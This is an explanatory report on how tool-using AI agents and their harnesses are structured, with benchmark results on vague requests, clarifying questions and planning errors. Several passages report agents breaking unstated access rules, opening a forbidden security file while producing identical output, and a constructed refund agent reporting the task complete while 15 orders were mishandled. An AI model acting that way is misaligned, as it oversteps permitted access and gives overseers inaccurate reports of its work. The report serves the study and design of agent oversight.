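# How tool-using AI agents are built: the layers between a goal and its effect

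## What does a tool-using agent consist of besides the model?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model inside a software system that lets it act over many steps towards a goal. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read program files, edit them and run tests; other agents search the web, fill in forms or deal with a shop's customers. The model produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the operations specified in the model's output, stores what has happened so far and applies any checks its builders added.

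The work is divided this way because a language model takes in text, sometimes with images, and produces more text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a function from a context to an output, where the context is everything the model receives in one call. Nothing carries over to the next call unless some other program stores it and supplies it again, which is why *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models stateless. The output also does nothing by itself, so a model can write "I have refunded the order" without any money having moved.

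For the output to have consequences, a second program has to read it and act on it. The usual arrangement is the tool call. The harness puts into the context a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts, and the model can then write a request in the matching format:

```
{"tool": "refund", "order": 1042, "amount": 45.00}
```

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model requests an operation, and the developer's application usually performs it and sends back the result. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers do this instead. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), stresses the difference between proposing an action and executing it. The harness may reject or repair the request, and the operation may fail.

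### What counts as a harness

The word "harness" first meant armour, then the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart. Software testers later used it for scripts that run code under controlled conditions, and machine-learning researchers for programs that run a model on a benchmark. De Macedo traces this history in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) because the benchmark sense still causes confusion. An agent harness is part of the system and acts while the work goes on, whereas an evaluation harness measures a system from outside. The formula "agent = model + harness" became common only in early 2026, according to Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, who analysed the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering* (2026). "Scaffold" is a near-synonym, and many papers use the two words interchangeably.

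De Macedo sets four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. The software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. It must give the model an interface for observing and changing something outside itself, and it must manage what enters the context. It must also contain at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A fifty-step limit enforced in code meets this last condition, but a prompt instruction to be careful does not.

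The condition about context is harder to defend. The smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues studied, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and does not manage its context. It adds every result to the end of a list, which grows until the run ends. By de Macedo's test, this is a naive wrapper, brittle on long tasks. Yet its developers report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. Those scores come from different models and dates, so they don't show which design is better, but a working harness can evidently be very small. Most of the code in the large ones serves other purposes, such as safety, error recovery, cost control and the user interface.

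### One pass through the loop

Consider a constructed example. A shop has an agent with access to its order records and its payment provider, and the manager writes: "Refund the customers we double-charged in March. Ask me before any refund over $200." The harness then runs something like this:

```
state = [the manager's request]
repeat:
    context = build_context(instructions, tools, state)
    output  = call_model(context)
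    if output has no tool call:
        show output to the manager and stop
    call = parse(output)
    if permitted(call):
        result = run(call)
    else:
        result = a refusal, or a person's answer
    state = state + output + result
    if a limit on steps, time or cost is reached:
        stop and report
```

The manager's two sentences are only a small part of the first context. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) lists what OpenAI's Codex places before the user's words: general instructions for the model, the tool definitions, a description of the current permissions, any standing instructions the user has saved in files, and the agent's working folder. Each message also has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The shop's agent would receive similar information,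 with the refund policy in place of the folder.

The model then typically outputs some reasoning and either a tool call or a message for the user. Here a sensible first call is a search for March payments. The harness has to parse the text of the call into an operation with definite arguments, and this can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Pi, one of the eleven coding agents, discards every tool call in an output that hit the length limit, because truncated arguments can still pass a format check.

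The builders decide whether a permission check comes next. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a generic loop in which the harness compares each proposed step with a set of policies, and a step that violates one goes back for repair before any tool runs. The mini-SWE-agent loop has no such check. It caps the number of steps, the cost and the running time, and within those caps it executes whatever command the model writes. The loop works with or without a permission check, so an agent that completes its tasks may not have one.

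After the tool has run, the harness adds the call and its result to the stored history and sends the whole history to the model again. In Codex, each new input therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one. This repetition is how a stateless model can appear to remember, but the history keeps growing. Bolin points out that a single request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can handle in one call. When the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. In many harnesses, the shorter version is a summary written by a model.

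The trajectory of a run is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results, and a trace is the stored record of it. The context is what the model receives at a particular step. At the start of a run, the context holds almost the whole trajectory, but after a compaction, a result that fills ten pages of the trajectory may be reduced to one sentence in the context or left out entirely.

Finally, the harness decides whether to start another round. In most of the eleven systems, the run ends when the model produces an output without a tool call, and the other stop conditions are backups. Google's Gemini CLI allows 100 rounds by default, Hermes (from the company Nous Research) allows 90, and Pi deliberately has no cap. If the model has changed program files and then offers a final answer without fresh evidence from a check, Hermes, unusually, rejects the answer and sends the model back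 to work. Without such a guard, the harness stops because the output contains no tool call, and it doesn't check the state of the files or the bank account.

### Eight layers between a goal and its effect

The pseudocode gives the order of operations, but it doesn't show where the rules behind `permitted` come from or who notices if they are bad. Dividing the system by role is more useful for following a request to its effect (a change in a system outside the agent, such as a payment, a deleted file or a sent message). Eight roles, or layers, are enough for this.

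| Layer | Input | Output | Usual location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A person's request and standing instructions | What should exist at the end, and the constraints on the way there | Model weights, working on text from the user and the organisation |
| Perception | Records, web pages, screenshots and error messages from other systems | Text or images that the model can use | Harness code; outside services determine what they return |
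| State | Earlier outputs, results and notes | The part of the past that enters the next context | Harness code, with files or databases |
| Planning | The goal and the current context | The next step, usually a tool call | Model weights; sometimes a separate planner in the harness |
| Authority | A proposed tool call, the person it serves and the rules | Permission, refusal or a question to a person | Harness code or an outside policy service |
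| Execution | A permitted tool call | An effect, and a result to report back | Harness code and outside services |
| Verification | A step, a result or a report, with evidence about it | Acceptance, another attempt or an alarm | Harness code, a further model call or a person |
| Governance | Records of runs, incidents, laws and company policy | Rules, limits and assigned responsibility | The organisation |

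A constraint, listed in the first row, is a rule about how a task may be done, such as the one in the manager's second sentence. An agent's authority can be narrower than its capability. The shop's credentials may let the agent issue a refund of any size, but the manager has permitted it to issue only those up to $200 without asking.

The layers are roles and don't each need a separate program. A single model output may contain an interpretation of "double-charged", a choice of which order to deal with next, and a judgement that its amount needs no approval, which is the work of three layers. Guo and colleagues find the same overlap when they match an agent's functions to the components of real harnesses. Each function corresponds to two or three components. Perception, for example, depends on both the code that captures a web page and the code that selects which parts of it to show.

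*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accepts such merging only if the boundaries needed for governance remain open to inspection and enforceable. If the same output proposes a refund and judges whether it is allowed, the system has an authority layer in name, but no one can enforce it, because a model that misreads the limit will misread it both times. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) likewise holds that written instructions to the model are part of its context and may shape its behaviour, but a mandatory check needs code outside the model's discretion.

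The last column of the table gives usual locations because the boundary between model and harness moves. Developers increasingly train models inside particular harnesses, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), and the models then learn to do some work that once needed special code. Anthropic trains Claude on its published definitions for tools such as the command line and the text editor, and says that Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalents that developers define themselves.

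The seven layers other than governance operate only during a run, though the state layer may keep information for the next one. Governance begins before the first step, when someone decides that refunds above a certain sum need a manager's approval, and continues after the last, when someone reads the records of a month's runs and changes that sum. In the pseudocode, it appears only as the source of the rules and limits.

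### Where the divisions come from

Engineers divided agents into layers long before language models could serve as one of the parts. In sense-plan-act, the classical scheme for robots, the machine reads its sensors, updates a model of the world, plans from that model and carries out the plan. Such deliberative designs make their reasons visible but, as Alenezi recounts, they are slow and fail when the world model is wrong. Reactive designs link perception directly to action. They respond quickly but cope badly with tasks that need foresight. Hybrid designs combined the two, often in three layers: a fast controller at the bottom, a sequencer in the middle that selected which behaviours to run, and a slow planner at the top. Rodney Brooks, who built reactive robots, rejected the division into functional stages.

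The loop in today's agents goes back to ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. A ReAct agent alternates written reasoning with actions and receives the result of each action before it produces the next. Sumers and colleagues classify it as an agent that has no long-term memory and proposes each action without weighing it against others. All eleven systems in the study by Barbaste and colleagues still run some variant of this loop, though several add planning modes or retries.

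A year after ReAct, Sumers and colleagues published CoALA, the first widely used framework for describing the whole agent. It draws on cognitive architectures, programs that psychologists and AI researchers wrote to model human problem-solving, especially one named Soar. CoALA describes an agent by its memory, its possible actions and its decision procedure. Working memory holds information for the current cycle, and three long-term memories store past experience, facts and procedures. In each cycle the agent proposes candidate actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it.

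CoALA has no permission check between selecting an action and executing it. This omission is understandable, because several of the agents it was meant to describe played Minecraft or lived in a simulated town, where an unauthorised action harms nobody. The CoALA paper does warn that an agent able to rewrite its own procedures might subvert its designers' intentions, and that actions in the outside world, such as a delete command in a terminal, could do harm.

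The reference architectures of 2026 cover agents that change files, databases and accounts. Most of them include permission, but in different parts of the design.

| Work | Main parts | Permission | Checking of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues | Memory, actions, decision procedure | No place | No separate part; candidate actions are weighed before execution |
| Alenezi | Model, control, memory, tools | Control layer, and governance across all layers | Observability across all layers |
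| Barbaste and colleagues | Loop, model integration, tools, memory, safety and permissions, orchestration, extensions | One subsystem, together with isolation | No subsystem; some loops include it |
| Guo and colleagues | Observation, context, control loop, action, state, verification and governance | Inside verification and governance | The same component |
| Gertler and colleagues | Orchestration, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, verification, runtime | A component of its own | A component of its own, together with record-keeping |

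Much of the disagreement reflects different purposes. Guo and colleagues want to know what limits an agent's performance, and for that question tests, approval gates and audit records can be grouped in one category. Gertler and colleagues want builders to disclose what surrounds a model, partly because the same model can score several times higher in one harness than in another. A single category would hide too much for that purpose. They include a component only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could affect capability, safety, auditability or cost.

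The best case for separating the layers is the difference between permissions and sandboxing, which puts technical limits on the files, networks and programs an agent can reach. A process can stay inside its sandbox and still delete something there that it had no permission to delete. A strict approval policy, meanwhile, does nothing to stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox. If a report describes only one "security layer", readers can't tell which of these failures to expect. In the eight-layer table, sandboxing belongs to execution because it limits what the system can do, and approval belongs to authority.

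In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) build a runtime around this second boundary. The model proposes actions, and the application that hosts the agent authorises and executes them. Jin and colleagues claim that this makes permissions and their consequences easier to inspect, but they don't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

Other schemes divide the agent differently. *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) summarises a six-part definition by Meng and colleagues: an execution loop, a tool registry, a context manager, a state store, lifecycle hooks and an evaluation interface. This definition has no part for permissions. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a seven-layer taxonomy that separates verification from governance and from observability. Its creators used it to classify more than 170 open-source projects.

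The meaning of "governance" varies more than that of any other term in this literature. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) draws it as a boundary around every other component. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), it shares a layer with data and knowledge, and a "governor agent" in that layer submits each plan to a policy engine and issues the authorisation decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) restricts the term to control over what an agent may do, as distinct from what the model is disposed to say. The last two use "governance" for much of what the table of eight layers calls authority. Keeping the terms separate helps identify what to fix, because a system that misapplies a sound rule has a fault in authority, while a bad rule that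 is applied correctly has to be changed by whoever sets the rules.

None of these divisions has been tested much outside software engineering. Gertler and colleagues say that their evidence comes from coding agents and that extending it to other long-running tasks remains a hypothesis. The same caution applies to an agent that handles a shop's money, where developers can't simply rerun tests after a mistake and the people affected are customers who never see the harness.

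### The refund run

The shop double-charged 60 orders in March, 5 of them by more than $200. In a correct run, the agent finds all 60, refunds 55 without asking, and asks the manager about the other 5 before refunding them. This run ends with the message "All customers double-charged in March have been refunded." But the system mishandled 15 of the 60 orders, and the message doesn't mention any of them.

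## How does a request become a goal and then a plan?

A colleague who knows the shop could work from the manager's two-sentence request for refunds, but an agent, and anyone who later has to judge its work, needs a full task specification with four parts. The outcome test defines what must be true at the end, in a form that someone can check. Constraints limit how the agent may get there. A list of authorised actions covers the operations it may use. A budget limits how much time and money it may use, how many steps it may take and how often it may interrupt people.

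| Part | A full version for the refund task | What the manager wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome test | Each order with two successful charges for one purchase in March has exactly one refund, equal to the duplicate charge | "Refund the customers we double-charged in March" |
| Constraints | The manager approves each refund over $200 before the agent issues it; no charge is refunded twice | The $200 rule |
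| Authorised actions | Read orders and payments; refund the original card; leave customer accounts alone | Refunds, and nothing about the rest |
| Budget | Finish today, within 300 tool calls and one round of questions | Nothing |

Even the manager's own words can be read in more than one way. A customer charged on 31 March and again on 1 April may or may not count. The $200 limit could apply to each refund or to the total for a customer with three small refunds.

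The goal in this task is the final state of the accounts. The $200 rule is a constraint rather than part of the goal, because two runs can leave identical accounts even if only one of them asked the manager first. The plan is the sequence of steps, which the manager left entirely to the agent. The agent may search payments instead of orders if that works better, but it may not change the goal or the rule.

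People often realize what they left out of a request only after reading a wrong answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep-research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had rewritten after seeing an answer. The last version added information in 176 cases. In 45% of these, the first version had lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population; in 37%, a precise term; and in 33%, a preference about the answer. The sample excludes questions that nobody needed to rewrite, so it can't show how common such gaps are overall.

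### What an agent does when part of the task is missing

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences by altering one kind of information at a time. They adapted 48 tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench collections, including log reports, meeting schedules and directory permissions. Each task had a fully specified version and six altered ones, in which the goal, the background or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. "Background" means the inputs, sources and operational details needed for the work. Huang and colleagues call this "context", but this report uses that word for the model's input.

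In one task, for example, the full request was to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal read "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal named the file but left out what to do with it.

Five models (two from OpenAI, two from DeepSeek, and GLM-5.3) ran in each of four harnesses, three times per task and condition. There were 20,160 runs, 2,880 for each of the seven conditions, each limited to five minutes. Every run was scored against the full specification, including rules the agent had never seen, and to succeed the agent had to both complete the task and comply with the rules.

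| Condition | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Runs with a question (%) | Estimated success if someone had answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specification | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Background ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Background missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
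| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points and unclear background cut it by 51.3. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished slightly more often than with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule.

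Unclear background also increased token use the most (tokens are the small units of text that models process). Those runs used an average of 66,600 more tokens than fully specified ones, probably because the agents had to find and compare possible data sources.

The 73-point fall reflects more than missing rules, because some of the altered requests also encouraged what the rules had prohibited. In the meeting-scheduling task, the full request prohibited access to protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warned that these exposed private data and credentials. The version with missing constraints dropped the warnings and added an invitation: "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule that nobody stated, but the result is still relevant to ordinary work, where a tool with a helpful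 name is often available alongside the one the user had in mind.

The finished work may not show that an agent violated a constraint. For one task, writing a report on access logs, Huang and colleagues compared runs of DeepSeek's larger model in two harnesses, under full and ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, even though some of the runs that produced them had opened a security file containing secret material.

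Good performance on clear instructions did not predict good performance on unclear ones. The two OpenAI models had the highest success rates with full specifications and the lowest average success rates across the six altered conditions. The harness also affected success, but the direction of the effect varied by model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the larger DeepSeek model's success rate on the altered tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

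### Which failures a question could repair

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that stopped to ask what it should produce counted as incomplete, even if stopping was the right decision. But many incomplete runs contained no question. With GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of the runs with a missing goal were compliant but unfinished, and in 57 of those the agent had not asked for clarification.

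To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the score of each run that contained a question. The new score was the average for the same model and harness on the fully specified version of the same task. Runs without a question kept their original scores. The estimated gain is therefore the share of runs with a question, multiplied by the average improvement in those runs:

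```
goal missing:         31.8% of runs × 75.5 points = 24 points
constraints missing:   4.9% of runs × 64.8 points =  3 points
```

The agents seldom asked about missing constraints, although an answer would have helped nearly as much as an answer about the goal. When the constraints were missing, the agents' questions addressed only 4.2% of the failures that full information could have fixed, compared with 37.0% when the goal was missing.

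The method assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then behaves as if it had known from the start. It also ignores anything the agent did before asking. If the agent opened a forbidden file and then asked for permission, the run gets the same score as one where the agent knew the rule from the start, so even the 3 points for missing constraints may be too high.

The difference probably arises because an agent stops working when it lacks a goal but not when it lacks a prohibition. If it has a file and no instruction, it has no obvious next step. Without the $200 rule, it can still issue a $340 refund as easily as a $34 one.

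A second benchmark, *LHAW* (2026), supports this explanation, although at first it seems to contradict AM-Bench. Pu, Lee and colleagues created 285 incomplete versions of office, programming and tool-use tasks. A language model marked removable pieces of each request and rated how critical each piece was and how easily an agent could guess it. Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the shortened requests and sorted the requests by whether the agents always failed, had varying results, or reliably filled the gap themselves. The final set contains all three groups. In some runs the agents also had a tool for asking a simulated user, a language model with access to the missing text.

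On the tool-use tasks in this test, the five models gained between 28.6 and 44.9 points when they could ask about a missing constraint. But Pu and colleagues use "constraint" to mean thresholds, filters and parameters, such as the budget for "a reasonable flight". An agent can see that it needs a price limit before it books. Huang and colleagues use the word to mean permissions and access rules, which an agent can break without noticing that anything was missing.

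The simulated user's answers helped, but Claude Opus 4.5 still solved fewer of the shortened tool-use tasks than the originals. Given three attempts at each task, it solved all the originals at least once, compared with 47% of the shortened ones when it couldn't ask the user questions and 78% when it could. The score on the originals is high partly because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus and two other reference models could already solve.

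Vague wording can be harder to handle than an obvious gap. In tests with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led the agent to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a deleted detail might prompt it to notice the gap. In AM-Bench, however, the observed success rate was lower for missing information than for ambiguous information in all three categories. Estimates of how agents would have done if their questions had been answered partly reconcile the two results. Agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous, and with answers they would have succeeded more often in the missing-goal runs.

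### Asking, assuming and the cost of an interruption

Decision theory offers a rule for when to ask. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the difference between two expected results:

```
value of a question = expected result if the agent asks,
                      hears the answer and then does its best
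                    − expected result if the agent does its best now
```

Suppose the refund agent is 80% sure that "double-charged" means two full charges for one order, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the manager also means duplicate shipping fees. If a wrong guess would cost the shop $300 to fix, acting now has an expected cost of 0.2 × $300 = $60. A question that settles the matter is therefore worth up to $60, which easily justifies a minute of the manager's time, while a question about the wording of the refund notice is worth almost nothing.

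The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs, which limits its use for constraints. If the agent assigns zero probability to a rule existing, the calculated value of asking about it is zero, however much harm a violation would do.

Interruptions also have drawbacks, which none of these experiments measures. Pu and colleagues list the person's lost concentration, the delay to the work, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. They tested the effect of the perceived burden on the user by changing one note in the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When told that the user was waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions across 300 runs, and its average progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and progress rose by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added about half as much progress each as the first 124. Whether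 they were worth asking depends on the value of the executive's time.

Models differ widely in how often they ask questions. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On the programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Much of the difference can come from the harness. In AM-Bench, the larger DeepSeek model asked in 47.3% of the altered runs inside NullClaw and in 3.0% inside OpenClaw. A shop that changes its harness may therefore also change how often its manager gets a question.

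Asking several questions in one message reduces interruptions, but it can make the questions harder to answer well. When Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions, compound questions were the most common fault it found.

Better questions can reduce the conflict between accuracy and effort. Pranav M R and colleagues hid some of the details in descriptions of photographs and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. With the same number of questions, the share of hidden details recovered rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, so the gain came from its questions rather than from better guessing. In a study of 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant also produced closer matches to a target picture, with fewer questions and in less time. When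 the trained models could decide when to stop asking, they usually stopped too early and recovered fewer details. The human participants could also see the target picture, which made answering easier than it would be for a manager trying to remember what happened in March.

Instead of asking for missing details, an agent can make assumptions. Wen and colleagues removed details from questions in three research benchmarks and gave them to three deep-research agents. The answers met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before, so the agents had produced well-sourced answers to somewhat different questions. Most often, they did not acknowledge that details were missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

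In three of the four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness of the gap. This doesn't prove that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may notice only the more serious gaps. In a research report, a stated assumption at least lets the reader see what the agent assumed and ask again. In the refund run, it would help only if the manager read it before the refund went through.

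An agent should therefore ask early about any doubt that affects many payments, and it can settle small, reversible matters itself. Rules about permission are different, because the agent may have no doubt that would prompt it to ask. Huang and colleagues advise users to state constraints first, then the required result, then the inputs. They did not test this advice, but it fits their finding that agents rarely ask about constraints. A constraint in the first message can still drop out of the context later in a long run.

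### Choosing the steps

Once an agent has a goal, it can choose its actions one at a time or plan them all before acting. An agent that chooses step by step, as in the ReAct loop, can respond to surprises, but it has no list of what remains to be done, so it may stop early or drift from the goal. If the agent plans first, a person or another program can inspect the plan before anything happens, but the plan depends on guesses about what each tool will return. Replanning combines the two approaches by revising the remaining steps when a result contradicts the plan. This takes extra model calls, and the new plan can repeat a false assumption from the old one.

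*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure the quality of plans separately from the quality of their execution. It has 4,209 cases in 22 domains. In 1,109 of them, the model has to write a complete plan, with every tool call, before it sees any result. In another 900, it receives a partly finished run and chooses the next one to three actions. The remaining cases add irrelevant tools (1,500), make an important tool fail (300) or have no solution (400). A judge model marks each plan as correct or not, grades how serious its defects are, and records which of six error classes apply.

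Results for two of the twelve models show how errors change with the form of planning. All figures are percentages of cases, and one case can contain several errors.

| Result or error class | GPT-5, whole plan | GPT-5, next steps | GPT-4o, whole plan | GPT-4o, next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.5 | 77.4 | 19.5 | 57.6 |
| Misunderstood goal | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Incomplete plan or early stop | 2.9 | 0.8 | 33.5 | 2.7 |
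| Violated constraint | 16.4 | 5.9 | 43.7 | 7.4 |
| Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite | 6.3 | 16.3 | 36.4 | 31.3 |
| Misunderstood tool | 2.3 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Invented fact or result | 3.8 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 2.1 |

All twelve models did better on next steps than on whole plans, and Sun and colleagues found the same gap when they compared the two forms on 300 matched cases. One correct step achieves much less than one correct plan, so this doesn't mean step-by-step agents are more reliable overall. The models' scores fell when they had to predict three steps instead of one. None of the models is newer than 2025, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute scores.

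For both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the most common fault in a whole plan was a violated constraint. In the refund task, an example would be a plan to issue every refund in one batch without the approval step. Errors in choosing the next step more often came from faulty logic.

Irrelevant tools lowered scores more on whole plans than on next steps. When Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's score fell by 22.0 points on whole plans and 6.7 on next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 12.3 and 0.9 points, respectively. A whole plan commits the agent to many tool choices before it sees any result that could show a choice was bad. Some weaker models' scores barely changed, but their scores on whole plans were already low.

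The cases with a broken tool come closest to a test of replanning. The best response was to switch to a substitute that Sun and colleagues had provided. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 78.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%. GPT-4o more often used some other tool for a different action. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases. A retry is sensible after a brief network fault, but it wastes the budget if the tool will never work.

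In the unsolvable cases, the correct response was to refuse. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%, respectively. Missing information is harder to detect because the model has to work out what a complete request would have contained, whereas a contradiction is already in the text. The same difficulty appeared with unstated constraints.

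Planners can take a budget into account if they know the prices. Sun and colleagues gave five models 106 tasks with alternative tools and a cost for each tool. Gemini 3 Pro produced correct plans for 91.2% of the tasks at an average cost of 12.5 units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82.5% at 15.4. If a request includes no information about cost, the planner has no basis for choosing between tools on cost.

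Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans lead to better work by running three models on 200 tasks in each of two simulated environments. ToolSandbox scores how closely a run matches a reference run, and τ²-bench scores the outcome. An initial plan helped only a little in most cases. On ToolSandbox, GPT-4o rose from 76.3 to 79.2, but Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 80.7 to 79.1. Criticizing and revising the plan once before execution helped more dependably, adding between 3.4 and 5.5 points on ToolSandbox and between 0.03 and 0.07 to τ²-bench's reward, compared with executing the first draft. But the critic was Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden reference material and was told not to leak it. A shop's agent would have no such material for its critic, and might not have a stronger model to consult.

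Review is less useful for a single step than for a whole plan. When InternVL3.5-241B reviewed its own whole plans using the six error classes as a guide, its score rose from 22.0% to 51.3%. Reviewing its next-step choices in the same way lowered its score from 79.3% to 72.0%, because reflection can replace a sound choice with a worse one. Criticism from another model raised the next-step score slightly, from 79.3% to 81.3%.

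Planning can also affect whether an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues tried four prompting methods with GPT-5.2 on office tasks with missing information. The agent that planned explicitly asked questions most often, in 80% of runs, perhaps because writing out the steps exposes what is missing. It also did best on the tasks that agents could not solve without the missing information, but the agent with the simplest method completed the most tasks overall. Explicit planning seems most useful when a request lacks essential information, and it may only hinder the agent on routine tasks.

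### The plan for the refunds

The refund agent reads the manager's request and arrives at this plan:

```
1. Search the orders for double charges in March.
2. For each row returned:
       if the amount is $200 or less, refund it
       otherwise, ask the manager and follow the answer
3. When no rows are left, report that the task is complete.
```

The plan includes the manager's rule, and each step is reasonable, but the agent has changed the goal. The manager asked it to refund every customer the shop had double-charged, while the plan covers only the orders that the agent's search tool returns. The two match only if the search finds every affected order.

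This fault in the goal leads to one in the plan. Step 3 tests whether any rows remain, and that test will always pass eventually, whether the search found 60 orders or 6. A sounder plan would get a second count from another source, such as the payment provider's list of March charges, and compare the two before reporting.

Letting the agent ask questions would probably not have helped here, because nothing in the request gave it a reason to doubt that its search was complete. Choosing one step at a time would probably have led to the same result, since processing the next row is always sensible. Writing the plan first at least means a manager or a critic could notice, before any refunds are issued, that it has no step for counting the orders. If the search does return all 60 orders, the plan produces the right refunds, and nobody has a reason to look for the missing check.

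## What does the agent see, and what does it keep from step to step?

The refund plan starts with a search, and the agent sees only what the search returns about the problem. The search tool produces text from the order database, and the harness places that text in the context. The model reads this text and never the database itself. Every observation is a rendering of this kind, whether it is a table of orders, the text of a web page, an error message or a screenshot, and it can be incomplete, out of date or hard to read.

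### What reaches the model

Harnesses shorten some tool results because a few long ones could fill the context. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code compresses large tool outputs and how OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, removes old ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a version of OpenCode that keeps the name and arguments of an old tool call but replaces its result with a placeholder. The model can see from the placeholder that something is missing, so it can run the tool again. But if a search tool returns only the first 50 rows and no total, the model gets no sign that rows are missing.

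The commands a model writes also affect how much it sees. In the same harness, the median tool result was 26 characters for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 918 for Claude Opus 4.6. A short result may be all a step needs, but the model doesn't see anything the result leaves out.

Computer-use agents, which operate a browser, phone or desktop by clicking and typing, often work from screenshots. A screenshot shows a single moment, so if the harness takes it too early, the model receives a half-loaded page. When Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded agents on live websites in *OSReward*, their software retook failed screenshots and checked that pages had stopped changing. It also checked every step for login walls, rate limits and the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, because the agent might otherwise have received a picture of a puzzle instead of the page it had requested.

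### Three ways to miss a fact

Suppose an order's record notes that the shop has already reversed the duplicate charge, and the agent refunds it anyway. The model may never have received the note, perhaps because the tool returned only the top of the record. It may have misread the note in the small print of a screenshot. Or it may have read the note correctly, and even repeated it in its reasoning, but still issued the refund.

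The wrong refund looks the same in all three cases, but the fixes differ. If the note wasn't in the context at that step, the fault is in the tool or the harness, and a better model won't help much. If the note was there, the model's written reasoning may show whether it interpreted the note correctly, although that reasoning doesn't fully explain how the model produced its output.

For the OSReward benchmark, Sun and colleagues had three annotators make this kind of diagnosis. The annotators reviewed every screenshot, thought and action in 1,019 runs by agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, working on the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. They tagged each of the 579 failed runs with one or more types of error. A perception error meant the agent misread text, missed a cue such as an error pop-up, or described a button that wasn't there. A memory error meant it lost or contradicted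 something it had learned earlier. A reasoning or planning error meant it perceived the screen correctly but chose badly.

Reasoning and planning errors appeared in 86% of the failed runs, so better perception alone would probably have fixed few of them, though a run could have several error tags. The benchmark can't show how often information fails to reach the agent, because a filter had already removed runs with blocked pages, network failures or frozen programs.

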